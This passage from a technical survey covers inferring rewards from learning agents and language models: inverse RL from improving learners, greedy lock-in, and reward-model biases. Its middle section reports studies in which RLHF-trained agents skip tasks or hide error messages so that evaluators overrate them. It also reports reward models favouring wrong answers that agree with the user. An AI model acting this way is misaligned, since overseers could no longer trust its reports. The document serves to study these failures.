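Tests on simulated robots gave more mixed results. Scores were scaled so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1, so a score above 1 meant that the observer's agent had outperformed the learner's last observed policy. The agent scored 1.54 on a reaching task, 1.40 with a running robot and 1.53 with a four-legged one. With a one-legged hopping robot it scored −0.99, far worse than the learner's first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the robot fell over so often early in training that the method inferred a reward for lying on the ground. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the recovered reward treated the learner's early failures as preferences.

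Soft policy improvement is a strong assumption. If an action has no later consequences, the second term in the formula disappears and the old policy no longer affects the inference. The observer then treats the new policy as that of a Boltzmann agent that has finished learning. If the learner is in fact improving in small steps, the observer makes the same errors as one who saw only the new policy.

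Most neural networks learn in small steps. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) assume that the learner adjusts its parameters along the gradient, the direction that increases its expected reward fastest. The observer looks for the reward that best explains the direction and size of each adjustment. The policy does not have to improve at every step, since a step along the gradient can overshoot.

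A choice between two options shows how this works. Describe the policy by a single parameter, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of choosing A. A gradient step with learning rate η then changes the log-odds by η × p × (1 − p) × (R(A) − R(B)), so the observer can calculate:

R(A) − R(B) = (change in log-odds) / (η × p × (1 − p))

Suppose the learning rate is 0.4 and one update raises the probability of A from 20 to 22.1 per cent. The log-odds rise by about 0.13, and dividing by 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 gives a gap of about 2 in favour of A. The direction of the change is enough to show that A is favoured, but an observer who looked only at the new policy would wrongly conclude that the learner prefers B, because it still chooses B 78 per cent of the time.

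In this way, the observer recovers the feedback signal that drove the update, which may not be what the learner has come to pursue. If the observer doesn't know the learning rate, they can recover only the relative sizes of the rewards, because halving every reward and doubling the learning rate would produce the same update. The observer can infer nothing from a learner that has finished training, because its gradient is zero.

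Ramponi and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows, such as the region of a grid the agent is in. In their grid world, one update was enough to recover the weights if the observer could estimate the gradient accurately, and several updates made up for a noisier estimate. Their method also worked on learners that used Q-learning or soft updates. The earlier method failed on a gradient learner and needed more updates for two of the others.

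The gradient method also found a good reward for the hopping robot, but its comparison with the earlier method is not entirely fair. Ramponi and colleagues supplied two sensible features, how far the robot had moved and how much effort its action took, whereas the earlier method had to fit a neural network with no such help. A reward built from those two features has no term for lying on the ground. In both groups' robot experiments, the observer saw only updates from the tenth onwards, and Ramponi and colleagues explain that the first ones were too noisy. These tests therefore do not show that an observer can use the earliest stage of learning, when the learner makes the most mistakes.

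Both methods need to know which version of the policy produced which behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. The observer sees only a stream of states and actions from a learner whose policy keeps changing. It groups successive episodes into bundles, fits one policy to each bundle as if the learner had not changed during it, and trains a neural network to find a reward that explains the differences between bundles. A larger bundle provides more data but mixes policies that differ more. The method also assumes that the learner makes gradient updates with a small, known learning rate.

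They tested it on one 7-by-7 grid, with episodes grouped into bundles of 15. A new agent trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. The first 750 of 5,000 episodes were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. Estimates varied most for the squares the learner had seldom visited, much as one would expect from the bandit results. Guessing the wrong size for the learner's network usually did little harm, but the score fell to 46.9 with a network twice as wide.

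In some settings the observer can see the gradients themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes algorithms that estimate a learner's reward in real time from noisy gradients and can track changes in that reward. The motivating example is an adversary's radar that adapts as it learns. A developer has much easier access to its own model's gradients than an observer has to those of an adversary's radar.

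### When the learner settles on the wrong choice

All these methods assume that learning mostly works. The bandit estimators need a learner with low regret, the Boltzmann result needs estimates that converge on the truth, and the policy-comparison methods need updates that at least approximately follow the true reward. A simple learner can violate this assumption even when its feedback is faultless.

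Suppose an assistant has two search tools. Tool A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and tool B 50 per cent. The assistant tries each once and is then greedy, always using the tool with the better average so far. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A fails and B succeeds, which makes A's average 0 and B's 1. B's average will fall towards 0.5 as the searches add up, but it can never reach 0 because B has succeeded once, so the assistant never tries A again.

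The overall risk is higher than 15 per cent. Both tools fail their first trial with probability 0.15, and if the assistant breaks ties by tossing a coin, whichever tool succeeds first keeps the lead for good. That tool will be B five times out of twelve, which brings the risk to about 21 per cent. There is some further risk if both tools succeed at first. This is lock-in through too little exploration, because the assistant stopped collecting the signal about A after one unlucky result, even though that signal was accurate on average.

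An observer who sees only the choices will draw the wrong conclusion. If it copies the last action, it chooses B. If it assumes the choices are Boltzmann-rational with a rationality of 1, and A was tried only once, it estimates a gap of 9.2 points in favour of B after 10,000 searches and 13.8 after a million. The true gap is 0.2 in favour of A. This does not contradict the theorems, because the assistant loses 0.2 points per search for ever and so does not have low regret. But an observer who cannot see the rewards cannot check this, because an assistant that had correctly settled on the better tool would make the same choices.

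An observer who knows the algorithm can avoid false certainty, but still lacks the information that more exploration would have provided. Suppose the observer knows that the assistant is greedy, and that one tool succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the other 50, but not which is which. Leaving ties aside, it can deduce that A failed its trial and B succeeded. That result had a probability of 0.15 if A is the better tool and 0.35 if B is, so the observer should be 70 per cent confident that B is better. A million more searches should not change that confidence, because a greedy assistant in this position would use B every time whichever tool was better.

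Starting with more trials helps less than one might expect. The chance that A would fail ten trials in a row is only about six in a million, but the assistant can get stuck without such a bad run if A starts with a low average and B's average never drops below it. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that permanent failure is far more likely than the chance of an unbroken run of failures would suggest. Occasional short bursts of exploration may not be enough either. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a series of users who each make a few choices and explore only for their own benefit, and finds some chance of permanent failure in every case its model covers.

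Whether a greedy learner can get stuck depends on what its experience with one option reveals about the others. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact condition for problems with finitely many possible reward functions. A greedy learner can fail permanently if there is a "decoy", an alternative set of rewards in which the inferior option gives the same reward as it really does but is the best one available. For the assistant, a decoy is a world in which B succeeds 50 per cent of the time and A only 30. If the assistant always uses B, it keeps seeing a 50 per cent success rate and never tests whether A's rate is really 30. If it knew that the two success rates add up to 120 per cent, there would be no decoy, because learning that B succeeds half the time would show that A succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

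*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that greedy learners can outperform standard exploring algorithms when there are many arms and relatively little time, because moving from one disappointing arm to the next already provides some exploration. Varied situations can also lead a greedy learner to explore. However, these results concern how much reward the learner collects, and a learner that has found a good enough arm may still give the observer little information about the others.

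A small amount of deliberate exploration would keep the assistant from staying stuck on B. If it picked a tool at random for 5 per cent of its searches, it would use A about 250 times in 10,000 even while it favoured B. That is easily enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. The assistant would then switch to A, and the observer could infer from its choices that A is better. With continued exploration, it would lose only 0.005 per search after switching, compared with 0.2 if it stayed with B. Language models can also stop exploring when training narrows the range of their answers.

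If the learner has already stopped learning, the observer can still avoid assuming that it behaves optimally. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note that methods which fit a probability model to behaviour tend to give high rewards to whatever the agent does often. Their own method instead requires an upper limit on how far each agent falls short of the best possible result, and keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. With sufficiently varied agents and accurate limits, it can recover the right set of rewards even if none of the agents is close to optimal.

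For the stuck assistant, a limit of 0.2 would keep the true rewards in the set, along with all those under which B is better. If the engineer added another assistant that had settled on A, and gave it a limit of 0, this would exclude every reward function that ranks B above A. But to set those limits, the engineer would already need outside evidence that the assistant using A was the one that chose correctly.

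## How the trainer's blind spots pass into the recovered reward

The assistant that got stuck on the worse search tool had accurate feedback but stopped collecting it too early. In other cases the feedback leaves something out. For example, raters who never open an assistant's sources cannot reward it for citing real ones. The reward an engineer infers from that assistant's behaviour will also leave out whether the sources are real, however long the record is and however well the engineer knows the learning algorithm.

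### The limit on what feedback can reveal

The company's intended objective influences what its raters reward, their feedback shapes the assistant's behaviour, and the engineer infers a reward from that behaviour:

intended objective → feedback signal → behaviour → recovered reward

Any of these steps can lose information about the intended objective, and no later step can restore it. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. If I(X; Y) stands for how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, then:

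I(objective; recovered reward) ≤ I(objective; behaviour) ≤ I(objective; feedback)

Suppose an outsider doesn't know whether the company values correct answers or whether it values genuine sources, and considers all four combinations equally likely. The raters check the answers but not the sources, so their feedback can reveal at most whether the company values correct answers. That can raise the outsider's chance of guessing the right combination from 25 to 50 per cent, and no analysis of the assistant can raise it further.

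Suppose two companies both value correct answers, but only one also values genuine sources. Neither company's raters open the sources, so both groups would give any answer the same score. If the companies train the same starting model in the same way, any given sequence of outputs is equally likely at either company, and so is any given set of weights. An engineer who studied the finished policy, the successive updates or the gradients would have no more reason to attribute them to one company than to the other.

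The argument assumes that the engineer learns about the objective only through the feedback. But a language model has usually read a great deal of human writing before any rater scores it, including complaints about invented sources, so it may avoid inventing sources even if no rater ever penalised it for doing so. The recovered reward might then include a term for genuine sources. That term would be good evidence of what people in general want, but it would look the same at both companies. Someone who was 90 per cent sure beforehand that a company values genuine sources should therefore still be 90 per cent sure after studying its assistant.

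The inequality also does not limit what further computation can extract from the feedback. A learner that knows the rules of chess can work out moves that its trainer would never have found, because the rules already determine which moves are good. A reward fitted to many judgements can also be more reliable than any single judgement. A rater who picks the better of two answers 73 per cent of the time will favour it in most of nine independent comparisons 93 per cent of the time. But this improvement depends on errors that differ from one judgement to the next. If all the raters ignore the sources, collecting more comparisons reveals nothing more about the sources.

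New observations can help the engineer learn the intended objective, or facts that the raters missed, without relying on the original feedback. For example, someone can open the sources, run the code or ask the company what it wants.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF when the evaluator sees less than the learner does. The evaluator might see only a log file, for example, while the learner has access to the whole computer. From an observation *o*, the evaluator forms a belief B(s|o), which gives a probability to each sequence of events *s* that could have produced it. The apparent value of the observation is the average true value of those sequences, weighted by the belief:

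V(o) = Σ B(s|o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is the true total reward of the sequence. The evaluator compares observations according to the Boltzmann formula, but with V in place of G.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that if each sequence of events always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons recovers the apparent value V, up to a constant. Training then favours whatever looks best to the evaluator. The same holds for methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

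Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong. An evaluator overestimates a sequence of events if its apparent value is higher than its true value, and underestimates it if the apparent value is lower. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows:

- deceptive inflation if it looks better to the evaluator and leads to more overestimation on average;
- overjustification if it leads to less underestimation on average but earns less true reward.

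Neither definition requires an intention to mislead. To illustrate overjustification, Lang and colleagues describe a doctoral student who has one hour a week with a supervisor. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. This keeps the supervisor better informed but leaves the student worse off. Suppose RLHF selects a policy that looks best but is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. Lang and colleagues prove that the selected policy must then show at least one of the two failures.

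In one example, an agent has to install the NumPy software library, and the installation works half the time. With the default settings, the log stays empty if the installation succeeds and shows an error if it fails. The agent can also turn on detailed logging, which the evaluator finds tiresome to read, or skip the installation, which also leaves the log empty. A successful installation with default settings is worth 5 points more than skipping.

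Suppose the evaluator is 90 per cent confident that an empty log means success. Skipping the installation then looks 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points better than it is. It even looks better than trying to install NumPy, because an attempt produces the same empty log when it works and an error message when it doesn't. In the experiment, which used a simulated evaluator, standard RLHF produced an agent that skipped the installation, which is deceptive inflation. This behaviour also meets the definition of overjustification. The evaluator undervalues a success that leaves an empty log, by 0.25 points on average over successes and failures, and skipping removes that underestimate but lowers the true reward.

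If the evaluator is only 10 per cent confident that an empty log means success, a success that leaves an empty log looks worth 0.5 points instead of 5. The agent then learns to use detailed logging, which removes an average underestimate of 2.25 points but produces output the evaluator would rather not have. The best policy in both cases is to install NumPy with the default settings.

An engineer who inferred a reward from either agent would get the trainer's wishes wrong. The first agent's behaviour suggests that its trainer does not want NumPy, and the second's suggests that its trainer likes long logs. The trainer wanted the same thing in both cases, and the only difference was in how the trainer read an empty log.

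### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

If the engineer knows how the evaluator interprets each observation, the correction seems straightforward. The engineer can treat the evaluator's approval as applying to what the evaluator believed had happened, rather than to what did happen. When Lang and colleagues repeated the NumPy experiment with a reward model that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs, the agent chose the quiet installation in both cases.

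But knowing the beliefs does not always settle the objective. Lang and colleagues prove that a different objective G̃ would produce exactly the same feedback as the true one, G, if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where *c* is a constant and G′ is a change that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. G′ must also be a change that some assignment of rewards to individual situations could produce. They call the set of all such changes the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, a change of this kind can alter which policy is best.

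The NumPy example has no ambiguity, but a companion example about installing graphics software does. The agent in that example can suppress error messages, and a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not it does. The feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. Suppose the evaluator considers them equally likely and the average is 5. Both kinds could then be worth 5, but success with suppressed errors could also be worth 10 and success without suppression 0. A learner trained on the second pair of values would have a strong incentive to hide errors.

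This happened in one of the two settings that Lang and colleagues tried. The agent hid its errors even though the reward model used the evaluator's correct beliefs, and the average overestimate was 1.5 points, the same as under standard RLHF. In the other setting the agent found the best policy, which they attribute to luck because their theory predicts ambiguity there too. They also construct a case in which some objectives that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than maximising appearances does. They write that without further assumptions "no learning algorithm can pick out the true return function" from those that fit.

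Nobody forms a probability distribution over every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling beliefs about features, the properties of behaviour that an evaluator cares about. They mention a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. An engineer who knows about this mistake can treat the approval as evidence that people want the ball grasped, and stop rewarding the hand for hovering in front of it.

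In their model, the true value of a piece of behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by what the feature is worth to the evaluator. The evaluator's score uses the same worths but applies them to the features that the evaluator believes are present:

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature × worth)

score = Σ (believed strength of feature × worth)

The engineer can use the evaluator's scores and beliefs about what happened to work out how much the evaluator values each outcome, and then apply those values to what actually happened. Suppose the evaluator gives 1 point to a video that seems to show a clean grasp, and 0.4 to one that seems to show a grasp that damages the ball. Damage is then worth −0.6. If the robot later damages a ball out of the camera's view and gets 1 point, the engineer can correct the score to 0.4, even though the evaluator never found out about the damage.

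This works only because the evaluator once believed that a ball had been damaged. If no video gives that impression, the worth of damage never affects a score and the engineer cannot infer it. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the actual features of each possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes are present in various observations. This condition is also necessary unless the engineer can rule out some worths in advance. The observations do not have to come from the learner, so an engineer could show the evaluator simulated accidents to find out how bad they seem.

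The method requires the engineer to know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly the evaluator believes each one is present, and how strongly it is really present. The last is the hardest to know, because to correct the score for the hidden damage, the engineer has to know that the ball was damaged, which the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature called "goodness" would fit any evaluator, but specifying it would require already knowing the answer.

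Lang and colleagues prove that when the trainer's beliefs leave no ambiguity about the objective, a slightly wrong model of those beliefs leads to only a slightly wrong objective. Their bound on this error loosens as the beliefs get closer to leaving an ambiguity. Skalse and Abate's results on behavioural models are less reassuring, because very small errors in those models could have very large effects.

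Lang and Forré also relax the requirement of an exact model. A model suffices if it can represent every combination of true values and scores that the correct one allows, as long as it leaves no ambiguity of its own. This is the case if the evaluator's features can be calculated from the model's features by a linear formula that is also consistent with the evaluator's beliefs. They propose building such a model from a large pretrained network, whose internal representations may already include the concepts that people use. They call the proposal preliminary and have not tested it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) objects that modelling evaluators' beliefs requires task-specific ground truth or measurable beliefs, which limits its use in open-ended interactions. The objection is strongest for the tasks where evaluators most need help, because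 nobody has a reliable record of what the evaluators missed.

### When quality and a habit always appear together

Even raters who notice everything can leave the objective undetermined, because a comparison shows which answer they prefer but not why. This is a particular problem with on-policy data, where the learner's own habits determine which combinations of traits the raters compare.

Suppose that whenever the assistant writes a good answer it also sounds confident, and whenever it writes a poor one it sounds hesitant. The raters care only about quality, and at rationality 1 they prefer the good answer 73 per cent of the time. A reward model gives one weight to quality and another to confidence. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these comparisons perfectly, but they make different predictions about a good, hesitant answer and a poor, confident one:

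| Weights on quality and confidence | Good and confident beats poor and hesitant | Good and hesitant beats poor and confident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 and 1 | 73% | 27% |

Statisticians call this confounding. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help. A common way of fitting reward models penalises large weights, and in this example it would give weights of 0.5 and 0.5 because that pair has the smallest sum of squares. The reward model would then score a good, hesitant answer the same as a poor, confident one. If sounding confident is easier to learn than being right, further training may mostly make the assistant sound confident.

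A few exceptions can be enough to tell the three rows of the table apart. If 1 per cent of 10,000 comparisons set a good, hesitant answer against a poor, confident one, those 100 comparisons give an estimate of the difference between the two weights with a standard error of about 0.2. But such exceptions become rarer as the assistant's habit becomes more consistent, and a company that collects only on-policy data may eventually have none. It can create them by rewriting good answers in a hesitant tone and asking raters to compare the results.

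Confounding can strengthen a habit that nobody wanted, even if the learner is not trying to influence what its trainers infer. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) find in *Alignment Tampering* that preference training can amplify a bias that tends to appear in higher-quality responses, even when raters do not favour the bias itself.

### Biases in current reward models

A reward model can also have blind spots that the raters did not have. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and found several biases in all of them.

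Length affected the reward models in different directions. Each model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to school mathematics problems. An older model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer 49.5 per cent of the time when that answer was concise, no better than chance, and 83.7 per cent of the time when it was two to three times as long. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was long. One of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 81.2 to 56.2 per cent. The newer models' developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Implicit rewards can also have length biases.

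All five models also penalised uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Training an assistant on such scores discourages it from expressing doubt, and an engineer who infers a reward from its behaviour will recover one that favours confidence. The engineer cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the company wanted a confident assistant or just used a reward model that penalises hedging.

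Reward models can also favour agreement with the user over accuracy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time, with the leaderboard's top model doing so 31 per cent of the time. The order of the answer options also affected every model's accuracy.

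Reward models might also prefer the style of particular language models. To test this, Fein and colleagues calculated how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under a given language model than under a panel of others. They then checked whether answers typical of that language model got higher rewards. The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1 in absolute value, but the largest was 0.37.

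The reward models showed no clear preference for their own model family. All five favoured the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct most, including two based on Llama and the one based on DeBERTa. A reward model based on Qwen3-0.6B had a slight negative correlation (−0.05) with that model's style. The measure does not hold quality constant, so some of the shared preference may reflect better answers. Fein and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Malik and colleagues, which found that reward models rank answers from their own lineage slightly higher on average.

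Results are similarly mixed for language models that act as judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 of them and found that 8 favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 showed almost no bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses, it found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family. This bias did not substantially change how the models compared.

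*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models do not detectably favour their own writing. It describes the self-preference found in earlier work as real but small, variable and largely due to style. One study it cites found that judges raised the scores of models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Another found that rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Some of the remaining preference is deserved, because strong judges often favour their own answers to checkable questions when those answers are right. A company that replaces its judge with one from another family may therefore remove a small bias and keep a larger one that both families share.

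Engineers can correct some biases once they have identified them. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and unhedged answers, found the direction in which it differed, and removed the component along that direction. The average penalty for hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not change. The method also reduced length and position biases in several models. It did not work reliably for agreement with the user, because it tended to reduce agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Fein and colleagues consider the style bias too complex for this kind of correction.

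Correcting one bias can also shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment in which a penalty on length made a small Llama model's answers shorter, as intended. But the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Reward models use both length and confidence as partial signs of quality, so when one no longer raises the reward, training can shift to the other.

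Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers may not reveal this. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated from such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or makes the true result worse, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. A learner trained on the corrected reward will produce different answers, and the damage may appear only in those. The solution is to train a learner on the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to select from many candidate answers, and then measure correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user in the resulting answers. The paper surveys 30 published correction methods and finds none with enough evidence of this kind to show that it removed a bias instead of moving it.

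## Rewards read out of trained language models

A trained language model's probabilities already define a reward, so a company can use them to score answers without fitting a separate reward model. It can also infer a reward from a sample of the model's outputs. These methods all make assumptions about how expert the model is, and a half-trained learner violates some of them more badly than others.

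### The reward implied by a change in probability

In standard RLHF, a number β sets the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference policy, π_ref. The best policy, π, takes the reference policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by *e* raised to the power of the reward divided by β, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

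Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of any comparison between two answers to that prompt. The remaining term is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this relationship in 2023. DPO trains a language model on preference comparisons without first fitting a reward model.

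The formula requires that the model started from the reference policy and has finished training on the reward, but not that it is good at its task. Suppose a learner chose option A 20 per cent of the time at first and now chooses it 40 per cent of the time. With β at 1, its implicit reward favours A by ln(0.4/0.6) − ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.98, although it still chooses B more often. If the feedback actually favours A by 2 points, the learner has not finished training and will end up choosing A 65 per cent of the time, so the estimate of 0.98 has the right sign but is about half the right size.

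The choice of reference policy determines which habits count as rewarded. Suppose the half-trained assistant was already long-winded 73 per cent of the time when the company saved its reference copy, and has not changed since. Its implicit reward for length is then zero, even if earlier training rewarded length heavily.

### Wording and length in implicit rewards

Implicit rewards often rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than ordinary, explicit reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, using the same comparisons and loss function. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers that mean the same thing. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the answer's particular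 words.

Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word answers and fixed internal representations, the difference in implicit reward between two words missing from the training data stays at zero. If the comparisons only teach the model that "yes" is better than "no", the implicit reward therefore cannot rank "sure" against "nope", while an explicit reward model can if the internal representations are well organised.

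With longer answers, the result can be worse than a tie. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so making the chosen wording more likely can take probability away from its synonyms. In one experiment, the preferred answers expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right about 2 per cent of the time.

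More realistic tests used six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters:

| Training comparisons | Test answers | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New answers from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
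| Maths | Maths answers from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards degrade most when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. They did better than explicit rewards when the subject changed from chat to maths and code, which the wording mechanism does not explain.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 per cent of the time, but the model could not produce a single valid route.

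Implicit rewards can do better than explicit reward models on the learner's own outputs, which are the ones that matter in a closed loop. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to choose between answers in 500 pairs written by a learner. The learner's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent for an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons as the learner and 65.6 per cent for an outside reward model trained on 555,000 comparisons. Agreement with GPT-4o is weaker evidence than accuracy, since the implicit reward and GPT-4o may share a bias.

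The same work found a strong length bias in the implicit reward. For each prompt, the learner wrote 16 answers, and Chen and colleagues used its implicit reward to pick the best and the worst as a new training comparison. The best answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the worst, although lengths in the original preference data were almost balanced. After they subtracted 0.023 points from the reward for every character, the best answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the worst.

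Comparing only the best and worst of 16 answers can turn a moderate bias into a large gap. If the rewards follow a bell curve, those two answers lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average. If the answers to a prompt also vary in length with a standard deviation of 800 characters, a correlation of 0.37 between reward and length would be enough to make the best answers 1,031 characters longer than the worst on average.

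Training with the length penalty also reduced the average length of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 2,570 to 2,109 characters and raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 13.3 to 18.9 per cent. Doubling the penalty cut the average to 876 characters but lowered the win rate to 14.4 per cent. Without the penalty, answers still averaged 2,600 characters when half of the training data came from the original comparisons, so balanced outside data did not remove the bias by itself.

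### The reward in a model's own probabilities

Computing an implicit reward requires two copies of a model. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) obtains an "endogenous reward" from only one. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities in the same way that the Boltzmann model converts Q-values. One established form of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the Q-values that make an expert's text most probable. Ordinary next-token training already fits the logits this way, so they are a solution to that problem.

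To separate the reward for a single token from the later rewards in its Q-value, Li and colleagues subtract the value of the text that results from adding it. This step is the inverse soft Bellman operator:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where V(s′) = α log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α)

Here *s* is the text so far, *a* is the next token, *s′* is the text with that token added, and α sets how random the expert is. The sum covers every token *a′* that could follow. Over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel:

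total reward = α log π(answer|prompt) + V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so ranking answers by endogenous reward means ranking them by probability.

The rewards for individual tokens are less certain. Adding the same number to all the logits at one position changes V but not the probabilities, which is the shaping ambiguity again. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes the reward unique by choosing the one with the smallest norm, but the model's behaviour cannot confirm this added assumption.

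The expert in this method is whoever wrote the training text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says the method requires near-optimal demonstrations, and Li and colleagues' proofs assume that the writers are noisily optimal for the true reward. Under that assumption, common answers are good ones, but if many writers repeat a misconception, the endogenous reward will favour it. Applied to the learner that chooses A 40 per cent of the time, the method gives −0.41 and gets the preference backwards, because it ignores the learner's starting policy.

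The reward also tends to penalise length, the opposite of the bias that Chen and colleagues measured, because each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1. If every token has a probability of one half and α is 1, an answer of 20 tokens scores about −14 and one of 200 tokens about −139. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all answers have the same length, while some later work averages the reward over tokens.

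Li and colleagues prove two error bounds that depend on ε, the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token in any context. When the endogenous reward is used to predict which of two answers is better, the predicted probability can be wrong by at most αHε/2, where *H* is the length of the answer in tokens. For 1,000 tokens and α of 1, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.002, so the model would have to match each of the expert's probabilities to within about 0.2 per cent.

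The other bound limits how far a model can fall short of the expert. It grows with H²ε for the original model, but only with Hε for a model trained on the endogenous reward. Both are upper limits, so the tighter one does not prove that training improves every model. Because ε measures the distance from the expert, a model with an ε of zero would still make the expert's mistakes. Li and colleagues also conclude that repeating the process would not help, because the trained model is already optimal for the reward it would yield.

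The endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was higher for the better answer 70.2 per cent of the time on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best of four trained reward models. Its accuracy varied widely by subject. It was 91.2 per cent on safety and 84.7 on chat, but only 56.7 on maths and 53.2 on code, where guessing would give 50. Even so, training a maths model on its own endogenous reward raised its average score on five maths benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8.

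The endogenous reward depends as much on the prompt as on the model. It picked the preferred academic answer 77 per cent of the time with instructions suited to academic writing, but only 32 per cent of the time when the same model had instructions suited to literature and art. A reward read out under one prompt is therefore not a single objective that the model pursues everywhere.

Li and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful outputs that fit its learned patterns, and suggest periodic corrections from people or rules. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, find a related problem in writing tasks, where training with log-probabilities as the reward pushes the model towards predictable, formulaic text. They prove that, without a penalty, the policy that maximises this reward at any single step always chooses the most probable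 token.

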